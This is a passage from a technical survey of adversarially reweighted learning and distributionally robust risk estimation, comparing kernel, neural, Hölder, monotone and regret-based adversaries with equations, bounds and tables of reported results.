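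The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten random splits. The ranges for SPECTRE cover four ways of tuning it without group labels.

| Dataset and groups | Logistic regression | XGBoost (boosted trees) | ARL | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 59.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% | 53.9–59.0% |
| German Credit, sex and marital status | 54.7% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 61.4–62.9% |
| German Credit, the same groups split by age | 12.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 41.1–44.1% |

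ARL had the highest overall accuracy on German Credit, at 74%, and did well on the larger groups. On the smaller groups it did no better than XGBoost, which has no adversary. The standard deviations are large (25 points for ARL in the last row and 20 on COMPAS) because some groups contain very few people. On the census data, SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy, while the methods that reweight examples, including ARL, did much worse in some states than in others.

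The rerun does not fully replicate the 2020 study, because it measured accuracy instead of AUC and used a fixed learning rate, whereas Lahoti and colleagues tuned theirs. It also kept the original architecture, so it does not show whether a deeper adversary would do better. The comparison included neither of Michel and colleagues' adversaries. Even so, the results are a reason to compare ARL with boosted trees before relying on it.

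### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

If the KL penalty is too weak or the adversary learns too fast, a few examples can take almost all the weight. *On the Fairness Road* (Grari, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reports this for a later version of the likelihood-ratio adversary, which finds regions of the data where a model treats two known demographic groups differently and normalises the weights separately for each group. At low temperatures, most weights were close to zero and a few were very large. With no KL penalty, the adversary shifted weight from one example to the next until the model gave everyone the same prediction.

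In the log, the effective sample size of each batch falls towards 1, the largest weight approaches the batch size, and the weighted loss follows the highest single loss in the batch. ARL always spreads half of its weight evenly, so with batches of 256 its effective sample size can't fall below about 4. If the model itself is failing, the spread of its predictions also shrinks.

The KL divergence should be computed on a large validation set, because within a batch of $n$ examples it cannot exceed $\log n$. In a batch of 8, it stays below the $\log 10$ threshold even if one example has all the weight.

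Collapse is hard to reverse. For the likelihood-ratio adversary, the gradient of the objective with respect to the network's output for example $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i\Big[(\ell_i-\tau\log\tilde r_i)-\sum_j\tilde r_j(\ell_j-\tau\log\tilde r_j)\Big].$$

Because of the factor $\tilde r_i$, an example with almost no weight has almost no influence on the adversary, even if its loss has become very high. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a larger $\tau$ or a lower learning rate for the adversary is usually better than waiting for the weights to recover.

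### Cycling between groups

The players can also chase each other without settling. Suppose two equally large groups have losses $1-\theta$ and $1+\theta$ near the current model, and the adversary puts a share $(1+a)/2$ of the weight on the second group. The weighted loss is $1+a\theta$. With step size $\eta$, simultaneous gradient steps give

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta a,\qquad a\leftarrow a+\eta\theta.$$

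Each step multiplies $\theta^2+a^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the players spiral away from the balanced solution at zero. A KL penalty adds a term of about $-\tau a^2/2$ to the adversary's objective and changes its step to $a+\eta(\theta-\tau a)$. For $\tau$ below 2, the spiral then shrinks if $\tau>\eta$. Curvature in the learner's loss also helps shrink the spiral, but the example shows why a very small penalty works badly with a large step size.

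The average loss in this example stays at 1, so plotting it would not reveal a cycle. A cycle appears instead as a regular oscillation in the losses of particular examples, whose weights peak a quarter of a cycle after their losses. When the groups are unknown, one can record the adversary's weights on a fixed validation set and correlate them between checkpoints. A correlation that repeatedly turns negative and then positive again indicates a cycle.

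The evidence on how many steps the adversary should take per learner step is mixed. In a toy problem, Michel and colleagues gave the likelihood-ratio adversary up to 100. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, especially with larger adversaries, and training failed to converge at 100 steps. They suggest that simultaneous steps keep the adversary from reaching the solution that weights examples by loss alone. Grari and colleagues, however, found training far more stable when their adversaries took several steps per learner step, because otherwise the learner dominated them. The ratio therefore needs tuning, starting from one step each.

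Michel and colleagues' toy game with a linear adversary is not convex–concave, although they describe it that way. Whatever the adversary's parameters are, the weighted loss stays between the lowest and highest individual losses, and a bounded function on an unbounded space can't be concave unless it is constant. Stationary points are therefore not guaranteed to be solutions, and training can get stuck at one that isn't, even with a linear network and exponential weights.

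### An adversary too weak to find the hard group

A weak adversary is the hardest failure to notice because training looks healthy. The weights are nearly flat, as they are for a kernel adversary with bumps that are too wide, and the KL divergence is near zero. The same readings would appear if every group were equally easy.

A neural adversary may fail to single out a group because the penalty is too strong, the learning rate is too low, or the network can't represent the group. For example, a linear adversary can't single out people who are either young and rich or old and poor, because it only adds the effects of age and income. The adversary also has nothing to find if the learner fits the training data perfectly.

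To tell a weak adversary from an easy dataset, one can freeze the learner and train several new adversaries, with more capacity and a weaker penalty, on its losses. The losses should come from data the learner has not seen, split in half as in the earlier check on a kernel adversary's radius. If a new adversary reaches a clearly higher weighted loss at a similar KL divergence, the original adversary missed a harder weighting. Including a kernel adversary is useful because it can compute its best weighting exactly. If no new adversary finds a harder weighting, there may still be a hard group that the recorded inputs and labels do not identify.

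Planting a hard group is a check that takes less compute. One adds a constant to the loss of a recognisable 5% of the examples, such as everyone in one postcode area, and trains the adversary for a few hundred steps with the learner frozen. If the weights of those examples do not rise, the adversary is unlikely to find a real group of the same size.

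## Choosing between kernel, neural and other adversary classes

The worst risk that a program reports can differ from the one that matters because of the adversary's class, the sample or the search for the worst weighting. Write $V^\star$ for the worst risk over the shifts one cares about, $V$ for the worst risk over the adversary's class in the population, $V_n$ for the same quantity on the sample, and $\tilde V_n$ for the value the program reports. Then

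$$V^\star-\tilde V_n=\underbrace{(V^\star-V)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(V-V_n)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(V_n-\tilde V_n)}_{\text{optimisation gap}}.$$

The optimisation gap is never negative, and neither is the approximation error if the class contains only relevant shifts. Both make the reported value too low. The estimation term is usually negative for a model fixed in advance, because the sample maximum tends to be too high, so it can cancel the other two. In the earlier regression problem, the line with $\theta=1$ has an average loss of 0.83 and a true worst risk of 1.16, but an adversary that can give every input any weight up to the cap reaches about 1.89 on the sample. A very flexible network starts with nearly equal weights, so its reported risk starts at about 0.83 and rises towards 1.89 during training. It passes the correct value of 1.16 on the way,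 but the training log can't be used to tell when.

### Complexity bounds for networks

The complexity of a kernel ball of radius $R$ is at most $R/\sqrt n$ for a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$. Networks have a similar bound if one limits the size of their weights. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\,v_j^\top x),$$

where $x$ includes a constant 1 so that each hidden unit has an intercept. If every input has norm at most $b$ and $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|v_j\|\le A$, then

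$$\mathfrak R_n\le\frac{2Ab}{\sqrt n}.$$

This holds because $h$ is a weighted sum of single units, so the $h$ that best matches random signs puts all the allowed weight $A$ on one unit. Since the $\max$ has slope at most 1, the contraction inequality removes it and leaves linear functions, whose complexity is at most $b/\sqrt n$. The factor of 2 allows for negative $a_j$. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units.

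We compare the two bounds using a weight function $h$ that both classes contain. All inputs lie between −1 and 1, and $h$ equals 1 where the first input is below −0.6, falls linearly to 0 at −0.2, and stays at 0 after that. Two hidden units produce $h$ exactly, with $A=5.5$. Under the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\sum_j|x_j-x_j'|)$, the norm of $h$ is 1.4 with one input, and each additional irrelevant input multiplies it by $\sqrt2$. The table gives the complexity bound for the smallest class of each kind that contains $h$, with 10,000 examples.

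| Inputs | Kernel norm of $h$ | Kernel bound | Network bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.057 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1,028 | 10 | 0.50 |

A bound of one half or more is vacuous, because it would hold even for an adversary that can fit every noisy label. With one input, the kernel bound is about ten times smaller than the network bound, but it becomes vacuous first as inputs are added. Each added input increases this kernel's bound, even if a network could drop that input by giving it zero weight. An additive kernel, which sums one-input kernels, avoids most of that increase. Its bound for $h$ with ten inputs is 0.045, but its weight functions, like a linear adversary's scores, only add up the effects of single inputs.

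The network bound holds only if the program enforces the limit $A$, and ordinary training doesn't. For a network with $L$ layers of weights and no intercepts, the corresponding bound is

$$\frac{\big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln2}\big)\,b\,\prod_l\|W_l\|_F}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer $l$. Consider ten standardised inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. A common random initialisation already gives layer norms of about 14, 14 and 1.4, so with 10,000 examples the bound is 27 before training starts. A sigmoid output has slope at most one quarter and lowers it to 6.8. Getting below one half would take about 1.8 million examples. Bounds that count weights instead are no help here, since the network has 11,100 weights.

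A vacuous bound doesn't show that the network is fitting noise. It leaves the question to held-out data.

### What a trained network's value means

For a kernel adversary, the formula or the sort gives $V_n$ exactly. When the problem needs a convex solver, the solver also returns a dual value that is at least the maximum, which bounds the optimisation gap. Adding the estimation bound to the exact value or the dual value gives an upper bound on the worst risk over the ball.

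Training a neural adversary usually doesn't find the best weight function, so the value it reaches on the sample is a lower bound on $V_n$. Restarts can raise this bound but don't show how far below $V_n$ it remains. If the network is then frozen and its weights are applied to held-out data, the weighted loss estimates the risk in one particular population. This can reveal that a model fails in that population, but not whether it performs well under the other weightings in the class.

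The distance between a trained network and the best weight function is normally unknown. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, measure it on an easier task, where the network must learn a known density ratio instead of searching for the worst one. They use the earlier example of standard normal inputs whose mean shifts to $m$, where the correct ratio is $e^{mx-m^2/2}$. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and 10,000 samples from each population. It minimises

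$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P[r(X)^2]-\mathbb E_Q[r(X)],$$

which equals half the mean squared distance to the correct ratio, minus a constant.

At $m=0.5$ the root mean square error fell to about 0.065 after 200 steps and then rose to 0.127 by the end of the 2,000 steps. During that rise, the network's optimisation gap on the sample kept shrinking, but its estimation error grew as it moved away from the population ratio. The final weights still had the right mean and gave the right first two moments for the new population, so passing such checks is weak evidence that the weights are accurate. Enforcing the mean-one condition during training lowered the error to 0.094, and enforcing the two moments as well lowered it to 0.080.

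Enabe and Provasi enforce these conditions by combining a squared penalty with a multiplier that grows while a condition remains violated. For the mean's multiplier, a step size of 0.1 worked, but 1 or more made the weights collapse or explode.

For larger shifts ($m = 1.5$ or $2$), the network gave too little weight to the tail, and the second moment of its weights was 26% to 87% below the correct value. A neural adversary with the same weakness would understate the risk in populations far from the bulk of the training data.

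### A certificate for one weight function

Enabe and Provasi avoid the complexity of the weight network by certifying a single weight function, which they fit on separate data. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a learner that draws its model at random from a distribution $\rho$. The learner may choose $\rho$ after seeing the data, but pays for its KL divergence from a distribution $\pi$ chosen beforehand. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$,

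$$\text{weighted risk}\le\text{weighted sample loss}+C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln n+2}{2n-1}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $C=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of 10, the last term is 0.17. The size of the weight network does not enter the calculation. A second version of the bound holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a minimum, so users can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. For the same values and a minimum of 100 examples, the last term rises to 0.22.

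The method assumes unlabelled data from a known new population, so it involves no adversary. One could apply the bound to a neural adversary by training it on one part of the data and freezing it before computing the bound on another. Certifying 20 saved adversaries together requires dividing $\delta$ by 20, which raises the last term only from 0.17 to 0.18. The certificate would cover only those 20 weightings, not a worse one that training missed.

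The certificate missed its coverage target on real data. Enabe and Provasi tested it on a bank-marketing dataset split by date and on five pairs of US states in census data, with ten runs each. They required the fixed-sample bound to cover the true error in at least 90% of runs for the median dataset, but it did so in 70%. The bound held in every run on three of the six shifts. On the others it held in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, and the share of positive labels had changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points respectively. They attribute the low coverage to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which the certificate assumes is fixed. A change in the inputs alone can also alter the share of positive labels, so the pattern supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. An input-only kernel adversary relies on the same assumption of a fixed relation.

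The paper also compares its network with two kernel estimators of the density ratio. On five of the six shifts, classifiers trained with the network's weights had error rates at most 2% higher, in relative terms, than those trained with the kernel weights. But the kernel estimators used a default bandwidth and produced almost equal weights, with an effective sample size of about 97%, so this was mostly a comparison with ordinary unweighted training.

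### Both adversaries on a related problem

Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, analyse kernel and neural adversaries together, on a problem from economics. Suppose one wants the effect of schooling $x$ on income $y$, but ability affects both. An instrument $z$, such as distance to the nearest college, changes schooling and has no other link to income. The correct model $h$ then satisfies $\mathbb E[y-h(x)\mid z]=0$. The learner looks for such a model while an adversary chooses a test function $f(z)$ to make

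$$\mathbb E\big[(y-h(x))\,f(z)\big]$$

large, with penalties on the size of $f$. Test functions can be negative and need not average one, so they are not density ratios. The adversary's task is still familiar, since it must find a function that lines up with the learner's errors.

The main theorem bounds the learned model's error after averaging over $x$ given the instrument $z$. The bound adds a complexity term for both players' classes to the approximation errors of the learner and the adversary. The adversary's class needs to represent only the differences between candidate models after this averaging, not every function of $z$. The theorem assumes the game is solved exactly, so the bound has no term for the optimisation gap.

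That omission matters much more for networks. When both players use kernels, the solution has a formula that requires inverting a matrix, which takes about $n^3$ operations without an approximation. When both are networks, the game is neither convex nor concave, and Dikkala and colleagues describe it as intractable in the worst case. They train the networks with a variant of gradient descent designed for games.

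The simulations covered nine true functions, with 2,000 examples, ten treatments and ten instruments. The table gives the mean squared error for five of these functions, averaged over 100 runs. The third method is a neural adversary whose last layer is a set of Gaussian bumps.

| True function | Kernel learner and adversary | Neural learner and adversary | Neural learner, adversary with kernel layer | Tree-based learner and adversary |
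|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| Quadratic | 0.595 | 0.099 | 0.240 | 0.346 |
| Sine | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Step | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Linear | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The kernel method had a lower error than the plain neural method on four of the nine functions, but the two methods also use different learners, so the result can't be attributed to the adversary alone. Comparing the two neural methods comes closer to isolating the adversary's effect. The one with a kernel layer had a lower error than the plain one on six functions and a higher error on three. The tree-based method had the lowest error of all the methods on six functions. In a comparison with 300 examples, one treatment and one instrument, the kernel method was best on six of the nine functions, but no neural networks were included. In the image experiments,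 all the adversaries were neural.

The tree-based method repeatedly fits a random forest to the learner's current errors. If outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1, the optimisation gap after $T$ rounds is at most $8(\ln T+1)/T$. At the 200 rounds used in the experiments, this bound is 0.25, which is too loose to guarantee much. The bound also assumes that averaging two of the adversary's functions gives another function in its class, which is not true of finite forests.

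One compromise for reweighting text or images is to take a few features from a network trained on other data, freeze them, and define a kernel ball on them. The worst weighting can then be computed exactly, and the estimation bound applies because the features do not depend on the sample. The adversary will miss any group that the features fail to separate, and the required radius still grows with the number of features.

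### Hölder-continuous weights

Duchi and colleagues match the adversary to the learner's possible errors in a different way. They limit how quickly the weight function may change with distance:

$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le\big(L\|x-x'\|\big)^{p-1},\qquad 1<p\le2.$$

Functions that satisfy this condition are Hölder continuous. At $p=2$ it is the Lipschitz condition from the earlier discussion of guarantees, and smaller values of $p$ allow sharper changes over short distances.

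One version also keeps $h$ between 0 and 1. Like a kernel ball, it can only understate the worst-case subpopulation risk in the population. The second version drops the upper limit and instead requires $\mathbb E[h^q]\le1$, with $q=p/(p-1)$. Without the smoothness condition, its dual form is

$$\inf_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\frac1\alpha\Big(\mathbb E\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}+\eta\Big\},$$

which is never below the worst-case subpopulation risk. The weights that attain it are proportional to $(\mu(x)-\eta)_+^{p-1}$. If the conditional risk $\mu$ changes at a limited rate, so do these weights, and a large enough $L$ leaves the upper bound essentially intact.

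However, the target is less precise. In the earlier example of four equally common inputs with conditional risks 1, 2, 3 and 6, the worst half has risk 4.5. At $p=2$ the upper bound is 6, the risk of the single worst input, because the limit on the second moment allows a weight of 4 on that input.

The general guarantee also weakens quickly with dimension. For the second version, the estimation error falls as $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$ with $d$ inputs. At $p=2$ and $d=10$, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data, and at $p=1.5$ it takes about 4 million times as much. With a kernel ball of fixed radius, it takes 4 times as much. However, Duchi and colleagues prove a faster rate, $n^{-1/4}$, for errors that make the estimate too low. Those are the errors that matter for a certificate, and halving them takes 16 times as much data. The user must supply $L$, and too small a value can make the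 bound invalid.

Duchi and colleagues compared both versions with a kernel adversary in the simulation mentioned earlier, using 5,000 examples and 2 to 50 inputs. All inputs but the first are irrelevant and uniform between −1 and 1. They measured how far the trained linear model's true worst risk, at $\alpha=15\%$, exceeded that of the best linear model. They searched the smoothness limits and kernel scales over four orders of magnitude.

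Extra inputs hurt the kernel adversary least, but both Hölder adversaries did better overall. Duchi and colleagues say this is unsurprising because the worst weighting is a discontinuous indicator.

With one input, the excess risk of both Hölder adversaries became negligible as the sample grew, while that of the kernel adversary stayed high. Duchi and colleagues also tested models trained at $\alpha=15\%$ on the worst 5% of the population. Only the version with the moment limit still did well, probably because it had already been trained against weights above $1/\alpha$.

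This is the most direct evidence against kernel balls. However, tuning or training may explain part of the kernel adversary's failure, because a smooth weighting came close to the true worst risk in the earlier calculation.

Further simulations suggest that the slow Hölder rate is pessimistic. With 50 input variables, the moment-limited version beat both ordinary training and a joint adversary once the sample exceeded 1,000. However, Duchi and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, data that few applications have. Computation is another obstacle, since the dual has 25 million variables with only 5,000 examples.

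### Monotone weights

Sometimes one knows the direction of a shift but not its size or shape, as when a hospital expects older patients. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, let the adversary use any weight function that never decreases along a chosen order, subject to a cap on the weights or a limit on a divergence. The order can come from an attribute such as age, or from a rough estimate of the density ratio that one trusts only for its ranking. Their method evaluates a model that has already been trained.

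The monotone condition can provably be moved from the weights to the losses. One first replaces the losses with the non-decreasing sequence closest to them in squared error, then solves the ordinary problem without the condition. With a single score, a standard algorithm does the first step in time proportional to $n$ once the data are sorted.

Suppose four examples, in order of increasing age, have losses 3, 0, 1 and 2, and no weight may exceed 2. Without the monotone condition, the adversary puts all its weight on the losses 3 and 2, which average 2.5. With the condition, we first replace the losses with the closest non-decreasing sequence, which is 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 2. The worst half of this sequence averages 1.67, slightly above the plain average of 1.5. The youngest example's high loss no longer counts in full because the adversary can't raise its weight without also raising the next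 two.

For weights that are monotone in a single score, the class has complexity of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, and there is no bandwidth or radius to choose. It also contains sharp thresholds such as "over 60", which a Gaussian kernel ball leaves out. If the weights depend on $d\ge2$ inputs and must not decrease in any of them, the complexity is of order $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it with ten inputs takes about 1,000 times as much data. Gui and colleagues also construct a case where the unrestricted adversary gives a positive excess risk at every sample size although the true excess is zero.

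In the main real-data example, white wines were the available data and red wines were the new population. The aim was to build prediction intervals for quality that cover 90% of red wines. The monotone adversary reached that target using a ranking estimated from 50 wines of each colour. An adversary with only a KL limit gave much wider intervals.

Assuming the wrong order can hide risk. If the losses from youngest to oldest are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the closest non-decreasing sequence is 1.5 throughout. The estimated excess risk is then zero, even though a shift towards younger people could double the loss. The class also excludes shifts towards the middle or towards both ends.

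### Matching the class to the task

None of these studies directly compares kernel and neural adversaries on this problem. Duchi and colleagues did not test a neural adversary, while Lahoti, Michel and their colleagues studied neural adversaries but did not test a kernel ball. Dikkala and colleagues compared the two on a different problem. The closest test is the 2026 rerun of adversarially reweighted learning, but SPECTRE, the method it was compared with, was not limited to reweighting. The choices below therefore rest mainly on the error bounds and the computation required. All the upper bounds in the table assume covariate shift and a model fixed before the certification data are used.

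| Inputs that may shift | Labelled examples | Certificate | Computing budget | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, direction known | A thousand or more | Upper bound for monotone shifts | A sort | Monotone weights |
| Up to about five numbers | Ten thousand or more | Upper bound for shifts in the ball | One $n\times n$ matrix | Kernel ball with a Laplace or low-order Matérn kernel |
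| Up to about five numbers | Over 100,000 | Approximate upper bound | About $nD$ operations per update | Kernel ball with $D$ random features |
| A few numbers, irregular groups | Up to about 5,000 | Upper bound if the model's errors are smooth and $L$ is known | $n^2$ variables | Hölder weights with a moment limit |
| Ten or more numbers | Ten thousand or more | Upper bound for a narrower set of shifts | One $n\times n$ matrix | Additive kernel, or a kernel on the model's prediction |
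| Text or images | Ten thousand or more | Upper bound for shifts visible in the features | A pre-trained network and one $n\times n$ matrix | Kernel ball on a few frozen features |
| Text or images | Tens of thousands or more | None needed | Training a second network | Neural adversary, checked on held-out data |

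## Interpreting a high worst risk

Every adversary yields a single worst risk, which can be high for several reasons. The two-cluster example from the discussion of training shows how these causes combine. The model predicts one number $\theta$ for everybody, and the loss is squared error. As before, the majority cluster contains 80% of the examples, all with label 0, and the minority's labels average 1. The minority's labels are now noisy, with variance 0.6. The adversary may give the minority any share of the weight from 0 to 1, which a Pearson kernel on the clusters allows at $R=2$ with non-negative weights.

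Ordinary training gives $\theta=0.2$. The loss is 0.04 on the majority and $0.8^2+0.6=1.24$ on the minority, so the worst risk is 1.24. Robust training would give $\theta=0.8$ and lower the worst risk to 0.64, the minimum for any single prediction. A model with a separate prediction for each cluster would lower it to 0.60. The remaining 0.60 is label noise, which only cleaner labels or more informative inputs could reduce.

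### Comparing the ordinary and the robust model

Wen and colleagues designed a test for whether a model class must do worse on some shifts to do better on others. The test uses the idea of a pointwise dominator, a model for which no other model in the class has a lower expected loss at any input. If a class has a pointwise dominator, reweighting cannot change which model is best. With the log loss, any class that contains the true label distribution has one. The converse fails, since a class with only one model always has a pointwise dominator, however bad that model is. On real data, a class almost never has one.

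A dominant strategy has to be best only under the weightings that the adversary may use. Write $R_w(\theta)=\mathbb E[w(X)\,\ell(\theta;X,Y)]$ for the weighted risk. Then $\theta^\dagger$ is a dominant strategy if

$$R_w(\theta^\dagger)\le R_w(\theta)\quad\text{for every model }\theta\text{ and every allowed }w.$$

Suppose a class has two models, and the first model's loss is 0.3 lower than the second's in one region and 0.1 higher in the other. Neither model dominates pointwise. But if the adversary can put at most 60% of the weight on the second region, the first model always has the lower weighted risk, so it is a dominant strategy.

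The test compares the worst risk of the ordinary model $\bar\theta$, which minimises the average loss, with that of the robust model $\hat\theta$, which minimises the worst risk. If the two differ, there is no dominant strategy. Suppose that a dominant strategy $\theta^\dagger$ exists, and let $D(w)=R_w(\bar\theta)-R_w(\theta^\dagger)$. $D$ is linear in $w$, it is never negative because $\theta^\dagger$ is dominant, and it is zero at the uniform weighting because $\bar\theta$ has the lowest average loss. If $D$ were positive at some weighting, a small step from the uniform weighting in the opposite direction would make it negative. So $D$ is zero everywhere, $\bar\theta$ is also a dominant strategy, and no model has a lower worst risk. The theorem requires the uniform weighting to lie in the interior of the adversary's set so that this small step stays inside the set.

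In the two-cluster example, the gap is $1.24-0.64=0.60$.

Equal worst risks do not prove that a dominant strategy exists. Suppose the two clusters have the same size and their labels are exactly 0 and 1. Then $\theta=0.5$ minimises both the average loss and the worst risk, so there is no gap. Yet a model that predicts 0 is better whenever the cluster labelled 0 carries more than three quarters of the weight, so there is no dominant strategy. Wen and colleagues call such cases contrived and did not encounter one in their experiments. However, the gap is hard to detect even when the clusters are only roughly equal in size. With clusters of 45% and 55%, it is only 0.05.

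The comparison also needs held-out data. The robust model has the lowest worst risk on the training sample by construction, so some gap nearly always appears there. When the worst weighting is recomputed on held-out data, either model can have the lower worst risk.

### Results on benchmark and cancer data

Wen and colleagues first fitted straight lines to simulated data. The two worst risks were very close at every bandwidth when the true relationship was linear, but a gap appeared even at moderate bandwidths when it was cubic.

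They then used eight classification datasets and one on car fuel consumption, all from the public UCI benchmark repository, along with survival times for 1,523 cancer patients. The classification models used the hinge loss and the others used squared error. They trained the fuel consumption models on cars of one origin and tested them on cars of a second or third origin. The table gives the worst risks that Wen and colleagues report on test data for some of these datasets, averaged over ten runs.

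| Dataset | Linear, ordinary | Linear, robust | Gaussian kernel, ordinary | Gaussian kernel, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Cars, second origin | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Cars, third origin | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Sonar | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ionosphere | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Cancer survival | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

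The gap was statistically significant only for the linear models in the first three rows. In those rows, no single linear model is best under all the allowed shifts.

On the sonar and ionosphere data, the test found no significant gap, but switching to a Gaussian-kernel model cut the worst risk by more than half. Most of the linear model's worst risk was therefore avoidable, which the test could not detect because it compares linear models only with each other. On the cancer data, neither robust training nor the Gaussian-kernel model made much difference. This is consistent with survival being noisy given the recorded measurements, but 1,523 patients may also be too few for a flexible model to find a pattern in 40 features.

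The liver results need more caution. A model that gives everyone a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1 under any weighting, and all four models in that row did worse. The Gaussian-kernel results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.5. An unpaired t-test on ten such runs could not detect even the linear model's gap of 0.26, so the lack of a gap in the Gaussian-kernel results is weak evidence that the richer model solved the problem.

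The test did indicate where reweighting would help. Wen and colleagues trained linear models with weights matched to unlabelled data from a shifted test population. The loss fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on cars of the second origin and from 0.41 to 0.21 on cars of the third. For the liver data, they built the shifted test set by favouring examples that the adversary had given more weight, and the loss fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

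The experiments on the cancer data covered two shifts. In the first, one sex was the majority in the training set and the other in the test set, and reweighting left the loss at about 0.78. In the second, most training patients had stage 4 cancer and most test patients had earlier stages, and reweighting lowered the loss from 0.931 to 0.925. On another UCI dataset, about breast cancer, reweighting raised the loss slightly, from 0.076 to 0.080.

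### Minimax regret

Even an input-only adversary can exploit a whole region where labels are noisier, because the average loss is higher there. Training against it can then sacrifice accuracy elsewhere to offset errors that no model can avoid.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, therefore subtract the best loss that the model class can achieve under each weighting:

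$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\theta)=R_w(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_w(\theta').$$

The learner minimises the largest regret over all allowed weightings. A model with a worst regret of zero is a dominant strategy, so regret also detects the balanced case that the gap test misses, where $\theta=0.5$ has a worst regret of 0.25. Wen and colleagues had suggested a tolerance $\varepsilon$, counting a model as dominant if no other model beats it by more than $\varepsilon$ under any allowed weighting. The smallest $\varepsilon$ for which such a model exists is the minimax regret.

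In the noisy two-cluster example, let $q$ be the minority's share of the weight. The best prediction is then $\theta=q$. The noise cancels in the regret, so any other prediction $\theta$ has regret $(\theta-q)^2$.

| What the learner minimises | $\theta$ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| Worst risk | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
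| Worst regret | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Minimising the worst risk moves the prediction so far towards the minority that the majority's loss rises from 0.04 to 0.64. The worst regret is no lower than under ordinary training, because the large avoidable error has moved from the minority to the majority. If the noise variance were 1 or more, the prediction would be 1 and the majority would have no effect on it. Minimising the worst regret gives a prediction of 0.5 whatever the variance.

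Regret is not always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two populations.

| Model | Risk in population 1 | Risk in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 |

Minimising the worst risk selects C, but minimising the worst regret selects B, because B's worst regret is 0.5 and C's regret in population 1 is slightly higher. Choosing B over C raises the risk in population 2 by 0.5 for a tiny improvement in population 1. This happens because regret in population 1 is measured against model A, whose risk there is far lower than that of any model with acceptable results in population 2.

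### The guarantee for a class of weightings

Agarwal and Zhang's main theorem covers any finite list of weight functions $\mathcal W$, losses between 0 and 1, and weights of at most $B$. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the worst regret on the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $w$ in the list,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat\theta)\le\min_\theta\max_{w'\in\mathcal W}\mathrm{Regret}_{w'}(\theta)+O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}}+\frac{Bd}{n}\Big).$$

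Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest second moment of the weights, and $d$ measures the complexity of the model class plus the logarithm of $|\mathcal W|/\delta$. If some model is nearly optimal under every weighting, the learned model is too, up to the estimation error.

The corresponding bound for worst-risk training limits the risk under every weighting to the smallest achievable worst risk plus the same error term. Suppose the labels have the same mean in every population but different variances. With squared error, regret training then achieves a risk close to the variance in each population, whereas the bound for worst-risk training only guarantees a risk close to the largest variance in all of them.

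For squared error and a convex model class, the error term for regret improves to order $Bd/n$ when some model has almost no regret under every weighting. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case with just two weightings where a model trained to minimise worst risk has excess worst risk that falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

A kernel ball contains infinitely many weight functions, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. We can use the earlier uniform bound instead because it covers every pair of weight function and model. Regret is a difference of two risks, so the bound doubles, from 0.17 to 0.34 for the earlier linear classifier with $R=2$ and 10,000 examples.

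### Looking for patterns in the residuals

With squared error, one can measure regret without training a separate best model for each population. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, use an adversary that looks for a pattern in the model's residuals. For a model $h$ and a class $\mathcal F$ of test functions, the adversarial moment violation, with a penalty on the size of $f$, is

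$$V(h)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[2\,(Y-h(X))\,f(X)-f(X)^2\big].$$

The test function depends only on the input, so label noise averages out, and $Y$ can be replaced by its mean at each input, $h_0(X)$. Completing the square then gives

$$V(h)=\mathbb E\big[(h_0-h)^2\big]-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\big[(h_0-h-f)^2\big].$$

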